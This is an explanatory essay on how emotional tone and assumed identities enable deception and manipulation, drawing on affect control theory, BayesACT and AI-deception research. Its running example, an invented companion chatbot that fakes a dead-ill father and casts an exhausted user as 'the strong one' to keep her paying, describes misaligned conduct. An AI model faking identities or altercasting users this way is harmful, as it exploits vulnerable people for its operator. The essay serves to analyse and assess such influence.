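# Deception and manipulation through inferred identity and emotional messages in human-AI interaction

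## Identity, emotion and the three strategies

People share expectations about how a friend, a boss or a bully speaks and feels. A listener uses these expectations to infer who a speaker is from the emotional tone of a message, and to infer what the message means from who the speaker seems to be. An agent, human or artificial, can exploit this by sending messages typical of someone it is not, or by putting the listener in a role whose duties serve the agent. In 1963, sociologists named this casting of other people into roles "altercasting". In 2015, two computer scientists included both altercasting and faked identities in a mathematical model of artificial agents.

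In an invented case, a woman whose father has had a stroke talks to a companion chatbot at night when she cannot sleep. One evening she writes that she is worn out and plans to cancel her subscription. The chatbot replies that it knows how she feels because it went through months of sleepless nights when its own father was ill, and that talking to her is the only thing that has helped. It then calls her the strong one in the family, says that her brothers rely on her, and tells her that the strong one does not stop looking after people because she is tired. She keeps the subscription and buys the family plan.

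*Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) uses "identity" in the sociological sense of a kind of person in a social situation, such as a friend, tutor or scrooge. The chatbot explicitly claims the identity of a fellow sufferer. The woman also infers from its tone that it is a rather fragile friend, because she would expect such a friend to write weary, confiding sentences. The chatbot assigns her the identity of the strong one, although she never called herself that and had just written that she was worn out.

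Much of this impression comes from the affective message, the emotional part of a communication, which is conveyed through wording, tone or facial expression alongside the factual content. A tutor who sets a hard exercise also conveys confidence or contempt by how they set it. The chatbot's sentence about its father is a false factual claim. But if the chatbot dropped that sentence and kept the weariness and warmth, it could still come across as someone who has been through it, and checking its statements for truth would find nothing false.

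### Measuring affective meaning

Judging precisely whether a message "sounds like a friend" requires a way to measure the feelings that friends and messages evoke. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues found that people's reactions to very different things vary along the same three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (lively or quiet), or EPA for short. *Affect Control Theory*, by Robinson, Smith-Lovin and Wisecup, contrasts the dictionary definition of a father, based on his part in producing a child, with the affective meaning of a father as quite good, very powerful and somewhat lively.

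The instrument is a survey technique called the semantic differential. Respondents read a word and rate it on three scales, which run from "bad, awful" to "good, nice", from "weak, little" to "strong, big", and from "calm, passive" to "exciting, active". The middle of each scale is zero. The positions on either side are labelled "slightly", "quite", "extremely" and "infinitely", and researchers score them as 1, 2, 3 and 4.3, with a minus sign on the bad, weak and calm sides. The average across respondents is the sentiment, the stable rating that members of a culture share for an identity or a behaviour. *Affect Control Theory and Impression Formation*, an encyclopedia entry on the method, argues that as few as thirty raters can be enough because each reports a shared sentiment rather than a private opinion.

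Researchers collect these averages in dictionaries. For the Indiana lexicon, Francis and Heise, in *USA Indiana 2003*, collected ratings of 500 identities, 500 behaviours, 300 modifiers (words such as "angry" or "lazy") and 200 settings from 1,027 respondents. In that lexicon a professor scores (1.7, 1.8, 0.5) and a student (1.8, 0.7, 1.2) for evaluation, potency and activity, in that order. Americans find the two about equally nice, the professor much more powerful and the student livelier. These differences are larger than they look on a scale that runs to 4.3, because group averages rarely go beyond 3.0, according to the notes on an impression calculator hosted by the University of Waterloo.

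Hoey and colleagues report that agreement on ratings is high within a culture, even across its subgroups, that few concepts are contested, and that averages hold steady over long periods. Ratings do differ between cultures. Japanese and American respondents give professors the same potency, but Japanese respondents give students less. German students rate authorities such as employers negatively, while American and Canadian students rate them positively. Ratings also vary among English-language sources. In *Generating Emotionally Aligned Responses in Dialogues using Affect Control Theory*, Asghar, Kobyzev, Hoey and colleagues (2020), who built the theory into a dialogue system, put a student at (1.5, 0.3, 0.7). The first decimal of a rating therefore depends on whom the researchers asked and when. Anyone testing a present-day chatbot would do better with a newer dictionary, such as the *USA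 Online Dictionary 2015* (Smith-Lovin, Robinson and colleagues, 2019), which contains ratings of 968 identities gathered from online workers.

People also attach sentiments to machines. Hoey and colleagues cite experiments by Shank which found that people share labels for technological actors, share feelings about those labels, and see such actors as behaving socially. A chatbot that presents itself as a chatbot therefore already has a place in the space, and people have expectations of it that match that place.

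### From an event to an impression

Sentiments describe people in general, while an impression is what a listener feels about a particular person at a particular moment. Events change impressions. Affect control theory, which the sociologist David Heise set out in the late 1970s, describes an event as an actor directing a behaviour at an object, who is usually another person. In "A professor yells at a student", the professor is the actor, yelling is the behaviour and the student is the object.

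To find out what such an event does to impressions, researchers had respondents rate the same words twice, once alone and once inside short event descriptions, a few hundred of them. They then fitted equations that predict the second set of ratings from the first. There are nine equations, because actor, behaviour and object each have three ratings. The equation for how good the actor seems afterwards has fourteen terms, of which these matter most:

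$$A'_e = -0.26 + 0.41A_e + 0.42B_e - 0.10B_a + 0.12B_eO_e + \dots$$

Here $A$, $B$ and $O$ stand for actor, behaviour and object, the subscripts $e$ and $a$ for evaluation and activity, and the prime for the impression after the event. The coefficients come from the table in Kelly (2016), a master's thesis that reproduces Heise's equations for American men. An actor seems good afterwards if his identity was already well regarded and he did something nice. The product $B_eO_e$ captures the further effect of balance. Kindness to good people and harshness towards bad people both raise an actor's standing, while harshness towards good people lowers it by more than the harshness alone would.

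*How emoji and word embedding helps to unveil emotional transitions during online messaging* (Mostafavi and Porter, 2021) rates "shout at someone" at (−1.08, 0.85, 1.89), which can stand in for yelling. The professor's initial evaluation of 1.7 contributes 0.41 × 1.7, or 0.70. Yelling's negative evaluation subtracts 0.45, its high activity subtracts 0.19, and directing it at someone as well liked as a student subtracts another 0.23. Adding the constant and the nine small terms gives the professor an evaluation of −0.53, slightly below neutral. The other equations make the professor a little weaker (1.36 instead of 1.8) and noticeably more agitated (1.10 instead of 0.5). These results agree with what Hoey and colleagues expect most observers to feel about the same event. The student's potency also falls, from 0.7 to −0.37, although the student did nothing.

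### Deflection and the affect control principle

The gap between sentiments and impressions has a name, deflection. In words: take each of the nine ratings, subtract the impression from the sentiment, square the difference, multiply it by a weight, and add up the results. In symbols:

$$D = \sum_i w_i\,(f_i - \tau_i)^2$$

The $f_i$ are the sentiments, the $\tau_i$ are the impressions the event has just created, and the $w_i$ are the weights, which researchers usually set to 1. The sum for the professor and the student is as follows.

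| | Sentiment (E, P, A) | Impression after the yelling (E, P, A) | Share of deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 1.70, 1.80, 0.50 | −0.53, 1.36, 1.10 | 5.52 |
| Yelling | −1.08, 0.85, 1.89 | −1.04, 1.07, 1.34 | 0.35 |
| Student | 1.80, 0.70, 1.20 | 0.73, −0.37, 0.81 | 2.44 |
| Total | | | 8.31 |

This total combines ratings and coefficients from different surveys, so its decimals mean little. In Kelly's rough bands, people find events below 8 expected, those from 8 to just under 15 unusual, those from 15 to just under 22 weird, and those at 22 or above impossible to believe as described. A yelling professor falls roughly at the bottom of the "unusual" band, and most of the total comes from how much less nice the professor now seems. By comparison, Robinson and colleagues compute 2.0 for an employee who corrects the boss and 19.0 for a nurse who abandons a patient.

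Heise's central proposal, the affect control principle, is that people act to keep their impressions in line with their sentiments. Robinson and colleagues compare the process to a thermostat, with the sentiment as the setting and the impression as the room temperature. Deflection is unpleasant, and people try to reduce it. One way is to repair the impression with another act, so an employee who has corrected the boss might then do something close in feeling to "admire". Another is to reinterpret the behaviour, for example by deciding that the nurse was accommodating the patient's wish for solitude rather than abandoning the patient.

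When neither works, people change their minds about who is involved. If the nurse offers no excuse, the equations can be solved in reverse for the identity that would make the behaviour least surprising, and the nearest label is "malcontent". In the theory, this is how a listener infers identity from behaviour. Kelly's example of a man with a baby shows how identity, in turn, affects meaning. The same snuggling has a deflection of 6.5 in "father snuggles baby" and 12.2 in "kidnapper snuggles baby".

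The theory describes fairly loose tendencies. Kelly attributes about a third of the variance in people's judgements of how likely an event is to deflection. That is a lot for one number built from survey averages, but it leaves two thirds unexplained. The theory also largely leaves out institutions. For example, "command" and "arrest" have similar EPA ratings, although an intern can command a surgeon but cannot arrest one.

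What a person feels after an event depends on the impression the event creates of them and on how that impression compares with the identity they hold. For example, someone in the role of sweetheart who gets merely neutral treatment feels blue. By showing their feelings, people signal to others how they read the situation and who they think they are in it. They can also show feelings they do not have. The encyclopedia entry describes a wrongdoer who displays more guilt than he feels to persuade others that he is not the type who does such things. His display of remorse is an affective message that protects his identity as a decent person who slipped.

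The sender does not have to be human. *Mostafavi and Porter* consider a customer complaining to a chatbot about a late order. They treat the customer's emoji as modifiers of identity, so an angry face turns "customer" into something closer to "angry customer", with different sentiments and expected behaviour. *EmoACT* (2025) uses the same theory to generate emotions for artificial agents from the difference between an agent's identity and the impression that events have created of it. An agent with equations of this kind can compute which emotion fits a given identity, and can do so just as easily for an identity it does not have.

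### Where altercasting comes from

The woman in the example formed a view of the chatbot and also came to accept a view of herself, a process sociologists had studied well before anyone modelled it. *Some Dimensions of Altercasting* (Weinstein and Deutschberger, 1963) defines altercasting as projecting onto another person ("alter") an identity that fits the goals of the person doing the casting ("ego"), and calls it a basic technique of interpersonal control. The paper provides rating scales for six dimensions of altercasting, including whether ego treats alter as a source of support or as someone who needs it, whether ego presents the two as bound by a common fate, and how much freedom ego leaves alter to respond. In the pilot experiment, students who received negative and attacking responses tended to treat the attacker as their superior at the task and to shift the responsibility onto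 him.

Affect control theory offers one explanation for why a person would accept a role that someone else has picked. MacKinnon and Heise describe people as choosing actions that confirm their identities. Once the woman thinks of herself as the strong one, giving up does not fit that identity and produces deflection in her own eyes, so nobody needs to argue her out of it.

Altercasting drew little attention in persuasion research until Anthony Pratkanis took it up around 2000. He distinguished two forms, which AURA Lab's *Altercasting* illustrates with examples from everyday selling. In manded altercasting, the persuader tells people who they are, as when a fundraising letter opens by calling the reader someone who clearly cares about the community. In tact altercasting, the persuader plays a role that puts the other person in the matching one. For example, a salesperson acts like an eager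 novice, and the customer, now in the role of expert, plays it by buying with confidence. The chatbot used both forms. Calling someone "the strong one in the family" is manded altercasting. The story of sleepless nights is tact altercasting, because someone who confides a weakness invites the listener to be the steadier of the two.

Everyday altercasting is often mild. JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, gives the example of a health aide who calls a client "friend" so that the client will agree to bathe or eat. It also does not work reliably. AURA Lab summarises a 2010 field experiment in which Turner, Banas and colleagues left about 2,400 seemingly lost letters for strangers to find, some with a handwritten appeal that cast the finder in a role and some with a direct request. The role-casting appeals did not raise compliance, and negative ones lowered it significantly. The result shows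 that people do not always accept a role they are offered, though a note on an envelope is a weak test of what a chatbot could do over weeks of conversation with someone as it learns about them.

### The three strategies

In *Intelligent Affect*, Asghar and Hoey (2015) combined these ideas using Bayesian affect control theory (BayesACT), a version of affect control theory that treats identities as uncertain and gives agents their own goals. In this model, a shared rule called the normative action bias links each identity to the affective message that others expect from it. Agents can send a different message, which makes three strategies possible.

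An agent fakes an identity when it conveys that identity through affective messages that its real identity would not prescribe. The chatbot's real identity is something like "commercial software service", which does not call for confiding in someone the way a person whose father was ill might. Sending such messages counts as faking an identity whether or not they achieve anything.

Manipulation, in the model's sense, occurs when the target keeps its own identity and responds correctly to the identity the other party is faking. Suppose the woman still sees herself as an exhausted daughter, and keeps her subscription because she believes it would be wrong to abandon a fellow sufferer who has just said that talking to her is the only thing that helps. Her response would be right and even kind if the sufferer existed. She is mistaken only about who she is talking to, not about herself or what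 people owe each other. The everyday meaning of "manipulation" is broader and would also cover guilt-tripping by a chatbot that never hid what it was.

Asghar and Hoey use "altercasting" to mean that the target takes on an identity that complements the faked one and acts accordingly. The faked identity here is a fragile friend who needs a strong one. The woman takes on the role of the strong friend, so she carries on and buys the plan for her brothers. Weinstein and Deutschberger's definition is broader because it doesn't require a faked identity. Her real brother could sincerely call her the strong one and get the same result.

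All of this can happen in a single conversation, as it does here, but the two outcomes depend on different beliefs. Manipulation depends on what she believes about the chatbot, so if she remembers that it is software and never had a father, her reason for staying largely disappears. The role of the strong one is a belief about herself, which she could well keep even then. Someone judging such a case therefore has to ask what the target came to believe about herself as well as what she thought she was talking to.

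Asghar and Hoey show the same difference numerically in a small game where players can cooperate or defect. Each player is either a friend, rated (2.75, 1.88, 1.38), or a scrooge, whom people rate as thoroughly bad. For each pairing, they compute the behaviour that minimises deflection and measure its distance from "collaborate with" and from "abandon".

| Who acts, towards whom | Distance from "collaborate with" | Distance from "abandon" |
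|---|---|---|
| Friend towards friend | 0.4 | 23.9 |
| Friend towards scrooge | 1.7 | 10.5 |
| Scrooge towards friend | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| Scrooge towards scrooge | 9.6 | 2.7 |

A player who passes for a friend gains something if the other player is a friend, because that player becomes even more inclined to cooperate. The pretence achieves little against a scrooge, who tends to abandon friends too. To get a scrooge to cooperate, the pretender has to lead him to see himself as a friend, a strategy called altercasting.

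### Why shared expectations serve both sides

The rules that make these strategies possible exist because they are useful. The normative action bias lets people signal who they are without stating it explicitly. A companion rule, which Asghar and Hoey call the social coordination bias, covers what agents with given identities are expected to do. Together, these rules mean that two strangers can recognise each other as tutor and student within a few sentences and proceed with the lesson without having to calculate each other's goals. Asghar and Hoey liken this to fast, intuitive thinking, with slow deliberation reserved for when the expectations fail.

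A deceiver uses the same economy. A message can carry information about identity only if listeners respond to it predictably, and anyone who can predict the response can also try to cause it. An agent with spare computing power can start from the expected behaviour and search nearby for something more profitable. A small change can be enough. In the game, a friend facing a scrooge would normally try to reform him, which has a deflection of 4.6. By switching to something like "glare at", with a deflection of 6.0, the friend could defect and still hardly look out of place.

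Departing from the expected message is not always wrong. Asghar and Hoey give the example of a teacher who acts more ruthless at the start of term than her relationship with the students warrants, and whose students pass as a result. The model's definitions do not settle the separate question of whether a machine's display of emotion is deception.

They do imply that a listener's sense of oddity gives poor protection. Deflection rises when an event does not fit the identities involved, and, as Kelly notes, a low value means only that the event is in keeping with expectations. Jarring messages may expose a clumsy fake, but a good one sends just what a fellow sufferer would be expected to say, so the woman reading the messages has no reason to find them odd.

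## Deciding whether a case counts as deception or manipulation

A convincing fake gives its target little reason for suspicion, so someone else often has to judge the case, such as a safety reviewer with a transcript, a regulator or a worried relative. Six questions cover most of what they need to find out. This section answers them for the case of the sleepless woman and her chatbot.

1. What identity does the message convey? Tone counts as well as explicit claims. The chatbot comes across as a fellow sufferer and a rather fragile friend.
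2. Is that identity false? The assessor compares it with the sender's real history, abilities and aims. The chatbot never had a father.
3. Does the target rely on it? The woman does if she would have acted differently had she known it was false.
4. Whose role changes? She comes to see herself as the strong one.
5. Who gains? The company keeps a subscriber and sells a family plan. The woman gets some comfort, at a price.
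6. Would the influence survive an explanation of how it worked? Her loyalty to a fellow sufferer probably would not, though her belief that she is the strong one might.

The answers about identity, reliance and roles describe what happened, but whether it was wrong is a separate question. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two, because a hidden aim can be good for the user. In its example, a lonely person writes to a chatbot. A chatbot with the hidden aim of increasing dependence offers to be the one place the person comes to, while one with the hidden aim of improving the person's welfare gives support that leaves them free to turn elsewhere.

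To find out who gains, an assessor has to look beyond the chatbot to whoever controls it. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for the handsome Christian and Roxane falls in love with Christian, believing he wrote them. A companion chatbot's warm messages may likewise serve the aims of the company that runs it.

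Some experimental evidence supports asking about explanation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that named the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives as they appeared and explained how these might work on the reader. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without the interface, so much of the influence depended on people not seeing it. However, every participant faced a harmful model, so the experiment does not show how far the same labels would put people off honest advice.

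A user's satisfaction can also mislead the assessor. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) points out that someone who has gradually handed her judgement over to a system may be entirely satisfied. It recommends looking at how the decision came about, including whether she had real alternatives and could have disagreed.

### Where the definitions differ

Researchers disagree about how much of this a case must show to count as deception or manipulation. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), the standard view in philosophy is that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. Lying is narrower because it requires a false assertion, so a novelist or an actor in a role can say false things without lying.

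In 2023, Ward, Toni and colleagues turned the philosophical view into conditions that researchers can check in software. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates them. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes φ although φ is false, and S does not believe φ. Here, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true and would act differently if it observed φ to be false. The question about reliance is the same test applied to the woman.

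Intention also has a behavioural test. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make it willing to switch to another policy. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates this with a game between a defender, who is usually strong but occasionally weak, and an attacker, who attacks only if the defender retreats. The defender always stands firm, even when weak. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would choose the honest policy and retreat when weak. The weak defender therefore stands firm to prevent an attack by passing as strong.

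A company could try a version of this test on its chatbot by comparing conversations in which the user is about to cancel with similar ones in which she has already renewed. If the chatbot mentions the sick father only when the user is about to cancel, the story is probably related to keeping subscribers.

Other definitions leave intention out. *AI Deception* (2025) counts as deception any signal that leads the receiver to a false belief and then to actions that benefit the system. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) start from the person deceived. They point to the viceroy butterfly, whose markings make birds take it for the inedible monarch. They also point to people with dementia who receive ordinary baby dolls as therapy. Some come to believe that the doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their own bed for it, although the toymaker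 did not intend to deceive them.

The objection to such definitions is that they also count accidents as deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether it will trade on insider information and another to decide whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like deceit, but the program did not choose concealment for its effect on anyone. Better evidence would be a model that favours falsehoods specifically when they benefit it. Such a model would deny trades it had made, which protects its gains, more readily than it would confess to trades it had never made, which earns it nothing.

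Shkolnikov adds that an objective given to a character in the prompt is not automatically the model's own. This matters for companion chatbots, whose operators often write the character. An assessor can call a conversation deceptive in its effect without deciding what the model intended, and that is enough to justify protecting the user. The source of the strategy matters when correcting the problem, because a line in a prompt is much easier to remove than a behavior the model learned in training.

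None of these definitions of deception requires a false statement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real, recent crashes. Starace and colleagues report that a deceptive game character misled players by misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time, so fact-checking would have missed nearly all of its deception.

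Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, which need not involve a false belief at all. They describe manipulation along four axes:

- incentives: whether influencing people increases the reward the system receives in training
- intent: whether the system behaves as if it were planning for that influence
- covertness: how far people are unaware of the attempt
- harm: whether the influence leaves them worse off

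They think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation, because someone who knows about it is being persuaded if she meaningfully assents and coerced if she does not. That division fits some cases badly. A person can recognise a guilt trip, resent it and give in anyway, although she has other acceptable options and nobody forces her. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

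Harm raises a different difficulty, because any line between harmful and harmless influence involves a value judgement. For example, organ donation forms that enrol people by default increase registrations, partly because opting out takes effort. Carroll and colleagues note that one can call this beneficial manipulation, or say that it harms people by bypassing their deliberation. Because judging harm depends on values, Shen and colleagues leave it to their second stage, where the user's vulnerability, the power of the other party and the difficulty of undoing the action can all make an influence worse.

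| Definition | Needs intent? | Needs a false belief? | Needs hidden influence? | Part played by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, Ward and colleagues | Yes, judged by behaviour | Yes | Not separately | None |
| Deception, *AI Deception* | No | Yes | Not separately | None, but the system must benefit |
| Deception, Sharkey and Sharkey | No | Yes | Not separately | Decides whether it is wrong |
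| Manipulation, Carroll and colleagues | Disputed, hard to measure | No | Probably | Disputed, a value judgement |
| Manipulation, Shen and colleagues | A hidden aim counts towards it | No | Central, though no single feature is essential | A separate question |
| Manipulation in the model's sense, Asghar and Hoey | Not stated | Yes, about who the sender is | Not separately | None |

The chatbot in the example meets most of these definitions, so the choice of definition matters little there. It matters more when a system gradually starts to behave in a misleading way that nobody planned. Such a system is deceptive under Sharkey and Sharkey's definition but may not be under Ward and colleagues'.

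### Does a machine deceive when it shows emotion?

Suppose the chatbot had never mentioned a father and had written only that it was glad to hear from her. Robot ethicists have long disagreed about whether even this conveys something false.

Some writers think that a machine without feelings deceives people whenever it displays them. *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) summarises several of their arguments. Robert and Linda Sparrow argue that companion robots depend on people mistaking them for something else, and that merely believing someone cares for them does people no good. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, whom Danaher quotes, writes that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love".

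*Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015) splits the objection that emotional robots are deceptive into three claims and answers each. One claim is that the robot intends to deceive. The paper replies that present robots have no intentions and that their designers usually want smooth communication rather than deceit. Another is that the robot's emotions are unreal. The paper argues that people happily respond to artificial emotions in films and games, so an artificial origin is not enough to condemn them. The third is that the robot pretends to be a kind of thing it is not. The paper answers that a robot can appear as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion at home, and that it is not obvious why the laboratory appearance should have priority. On this view, people need emotion that is appropriate to the situation. The paper still advises designers who want people's trust to avoid robots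 that provoke the objection.

Coeckelbergh later compared such technology to stage magic. The designer and the user create the illusion together, and both bear some responsibility for it. People at a magic show know they are watching tricks, and a user who enjoys a friendly machine may be in much the same position.

Sharkey and Sharkey accept this for audiences who know something about robots, but doubt that it holds for small children or for older people with cognitive impairments, who may not know they are watching a show. They also worry that the illusion may lead a person to confide in the robot, take its advice or neglect human friends, and that relatives may visit less because the robot seems to be company enough. Defenders can answer that it is paternalistic for experts to tell contented users that their experience is an illusion, and *Are emotional robots deceptive?* makes this charge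 explicitly. But the charge is weak where the user would be upset to learn the truth.

Coeckelbergh's approach doesn't rule out deception either. *On Talkwithability. Communicative Affordances and Robotic Deception* works within this approach and argues that a robot is deceptive if it signals that people can talk with it as they would with a person but can't hold such a conversation.

Danaher defends emotional displays on other grounds. Nobody can observe another mind directly, so people judge each other's feelings by behaviour, and he thinks they should judge robots the same way. In his view, people are entitled to treat a robot's affection as genuine if it is consistent and reasonably complete across everything the robot does. His claim is about evidence, and he takes no position on what feelings ultimately are.

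A serious objection in the case of chatbots is that tender sentences alone would be weak evidence of tenderness. Carroll and colleagues note that language models learn to imitate the human text in their training data. A chatbot could therefore produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything like tenderness. Danaher would respond by looking at more of the chatbot's behaviour. A robot that signals affection and then acts against its user's interests may be a false friend, because its behaviour is inconsistent.

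An assessor can use that answer without deciding whether machines have feelings. The chatbot tells an exhausted woman that it cares about her and then pushes her to take on more, which is inconsistent by Danaher's standard. Danaher also distinguishes a robot that displays something it lacks from one that conceals something it has, as when its eyes look away while a hidden camera records. He considers the first mostly harmless and the second a more serious wrong. In the woman's case, the chatbot conceals a commercial aim. The father is false whether or not machines can have feelings.

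The plain "glad to hear from you" remains in dispute. Whether the performance view applies depends on whether the user understands the greeting as a convention. The assessor can ask her, or remind her that the chatbot may feel nothing and see whether she acts differently. If she carries on as before, calling the greeting deceptive adds little. If she had been staying up late to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings, she was relying on something she had no good reason to believe.

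### Four cases

The first three cases below are invented. The fourth, from Asghar and Hoey, is a teacher who starts the term by acting sterner than she is.

| | Undisclosed bot | Disclosed companion | Encouraging tutor | Stern teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity conveyed | Mother who got out of debt | Affectionate friend | Tutor with a capable student | Ruthless authority |
| Is it false? | Yes | Yes as a person, and the user knows | Depends on what the tutor does next | Exaggerated |
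| Does the target rely on it? | Yes | Varies | Yes | Yes |
| Whose role changes? | Reader becomes a fellow struggler | User may become a caretaker | Student becomes a capable one | Nobody's |
| Who gains? | The lender | User, company or both | Mainly the student | Students and teacher |
| Does it survive explanation? | No | Only if no other aim is hidden | Usually | Usually, in hindsight |

The undisclosed bot posts in a forum for people in debt. The lender behind a loan app runs the account, and the bot writes as a single mother who used the app to clear her debts. Readers trust her advice because they think she lived the story, so the advice loses most of its influence once they learn that the story is invented. Every definition in the earlier table that depends on a false belief covers this case, if the lender's purpose counts as the bot's intent.

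If a health service ran a similar bot for a kinder purpose, such as posing as a former smoker to help people quit, readers might benefit and the assessor could judge the case more leniently. The bot would still deceive readers about whose experience they were trusting.

*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) mentions "Grandpa Brian", an AI account from Meta that described itself as a retired African-American entrepreneur. Its biography was fictional but drew on the lives of several real people. Labelling such an account as AI discloses that no person is typing, but readers may still assume that the life it describes belonged to someone.

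The companion app goes further and says that its character, Mara, is an AI with an invented past. Mara's fondness is then close to role play, and a user who enjoys it as such is not deceived about who she is. Her faked identity is potentially benign because the user has agreed to the fiction of an affectionate person. But he has agreed only to what he knows about, and if Mara gets sad at bedtime because sad characters keep people online longer, the app has not told him the reason for her sadness, which matters to him. Danaher would call this betrayal because he thinks a company that sells a machine as a friend takes on some of a friend's duty of loyalty, and breaks that duty when it conceals aims that work against the user.

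In the third case, a tutoring program treats a struggling student as a capable one by giving her a hard problem and presenting it with confidence. This is altercasting in the broad sense, and good teachers do it constantly. Objecting to influence as such would be strange here, because a tutor that didn't affect what students believe would be useless. Carroll and colleagues make this point about systems that choose the order of maths exercises, and add that a student can consent to such influence.

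It is harder to judge whether the program is telling her the truth. Starace and colleagues separate persuasion from deception by asking whether the agent operates as though the claim were true. Asghar and Hoey treat the exercise and the manner of presenting it as two parts of a tutor's action, and an assessor can check whether the two are consistent. If the program sounds confident, sets problems that stretch her and helps when she gets stuck, it is acting on the belief that she can learn the material. If it praises her ability but gives her easy problems without telling her, so that she renews, its actions contradict its tone, and she may not find out until the exam.

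The stern teacher's act is manipulation in the model's sense, because her students keep their identity as students and respond sensibly to the person she seems to be. But it can be benign. Asghar and Hoey describe her manner as appropriate in a classroom though not at home, and her students benefit from it.

The teacher's case also shows that people can still approve of an influence that would stop working if it were explained to them. If she announced on the first day that she was putting it on, the class would probably take her less seriously. Yet many of the same students, told at the end of the year, would say she had been right. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people afterwards whether they approve of how a system has changed them, which is a fairer test for the teacher than whether her influence would still work once explained. It works less well for a companion or tutor that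 people use for years, because the influence may have shaped the judgement they use to assess it. For such systems, the assessor should also ask beforehand what kinds of influence the person wants, and compare the two answers.

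## Modelling how a listener infers identity from emotional messages

To judge whether a message conveys a false identity, an assessor needs to know which identity a listener would infer from it. Common sense is enough when a chatbot invents a sick father, but it is less helpful when the only clue is a weary tone, or when the tone and the facts suggest different identities. Affect control theory can be used to work out which identity best explains a single event, but it treats every identity as one fixed point on the three scales, so it cannot represent a listener who is 70% sure of an identity.

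Hoey and colleagues designed BayesACT to remove that limit. In their version, a sentiment is a probability distribution, so an agent can be unsure who it is dealing with and learn more from each message. The agent also tracks a practical task and can have goals of its own, such as getting a student through an exam.

### A decision with hidden facts

BayesACT is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Engineers use POMDPs for robots, spoken dialogue systems and tutoring programs, which all have to act on incomplete information. A tutoring program, for example, can only infer what a student is thinking from the answers she clicks.

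A POMDP consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the observations it may receive and a reward. It also specifies how likely each state is to follow another after a given action, and how likely each observation is in a given state. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the state directly, so it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the belief state can stand in for the whole history. A policy assigns an action to each belief state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

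Such an agent sometimes has reason to probe before it commits itself. In *Monte-Carlo Planning for Socially Aligned Agents using Bayesian Affect Control Theory*, the technical report behind their conference paper, Asghar and Hoey (2015) point out that an agent may temporarily raise deflection because the other party's reaction will show who they are. For example, it might ask a suspiciously warm stranger a blunt question.

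### What the agent keeps track of

The state in BayesACT has a practical part and an emotional part made up of eighteen numbers. Nine of these are sentiments, written $f$, which give the evaluation, potency and activity of the agent, the latest behaviour and the other party. The other nine are the matching impressions, written $\tau$. The practical part, $x$, holds the facts the task requires, such as whose turn it is, how skilled a student is or what each player has done in a game.

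The agent can be uncertain about its own identity as well as the other party's. Without that uncertainty, the model could not represent altercasting.

Actions also have a practical part, $a$, which is what the agent does, and an affective part, $b_a$, which is how it does it. Hoey and colleagues compare a tutor who says "Do this exercise now!" with one who meekly offers the same exercise as something the student might like to try. In their ratings, to "command" scores (−0.1, 1.3, 1.6) and to "suggest" scores (1.8, 1.4, 0.8), so the two are about equally powerful, but suggesting is much nicer and somewhat calmer. An agent can fake an identity entirely through $b_a$, without changing the exercise.

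### How a belief about identity moves

After each action the state changes according to

$$\Pr(s'\mid s,b_a,a)=\Pr(f'\mid f,\tau,x,b_a)\,\Pr(\tau'\mid \tau,f',x)\,\Pr(x'\mid x,f',\tau',a)$$

where $s$ is the whole state and a prime marks the value after the event. The three factors cover the sentiments, the impressions and the facts of the task. The impressions involve no chance: BayesACT computes them with affect control theory's impression equations. It feeds in the current impressions of the people involved, rather than their dictionary ratings, so the effects of several insults in a row can add up.

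The sentiments follow a rule with two terms:

$$\Pr(f'\mid f,\tau)\propto e^{-\psi(f',\tau)-\xi(f',f)}$$

$$\psi=(f'-M\mathscr{G}(f',\tau))^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f'-M\mathscr{G}(f',\tau)),\qquad \xi=(f'-f)^{T}\,\Sigma_f^{-1}(f'-f)$$

Here $\mathscr{G}$ lists the ratings and products of ratings that enter the impression equations, and $M$ holds their coefficients, so $M\mathscr{G}$ is the predicted impression. The term $\psi$ generalises deflection. It grows as sentiments move away from the impressions the event has created, and a large $\psi$ makes a set of sentiments improbable. If $\Sigma$ is diagonal and its diagonal entries are the inverses of the weights, $\psi$ reduces to the weighted sum of squares used in affect control theory. The term $\xi$ is inertia, which penalises sudden changes of identity. The variances in $\Sigma_f$ determine the strength of this penalty.

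The professor who yelled at a student shows how the two terms compete. His evaluation as a professor was 1.70, and the yelling created an impression of −0.53. Suppose the variance in $\psi$ is 1. If the inertia variance is 0.01, the observer's best estimate of his evaluation falls only to 1.68, so the observer still sees him as a professor who behaved badly once. If the inertia variance is also 1, the estimate falls to about 0.6, and the observer is much closer to seeing him as a different sort of person. The inertia variance therefore largely determines whether the modelled listener excuses a single bad act or quickly revises their view of the person.

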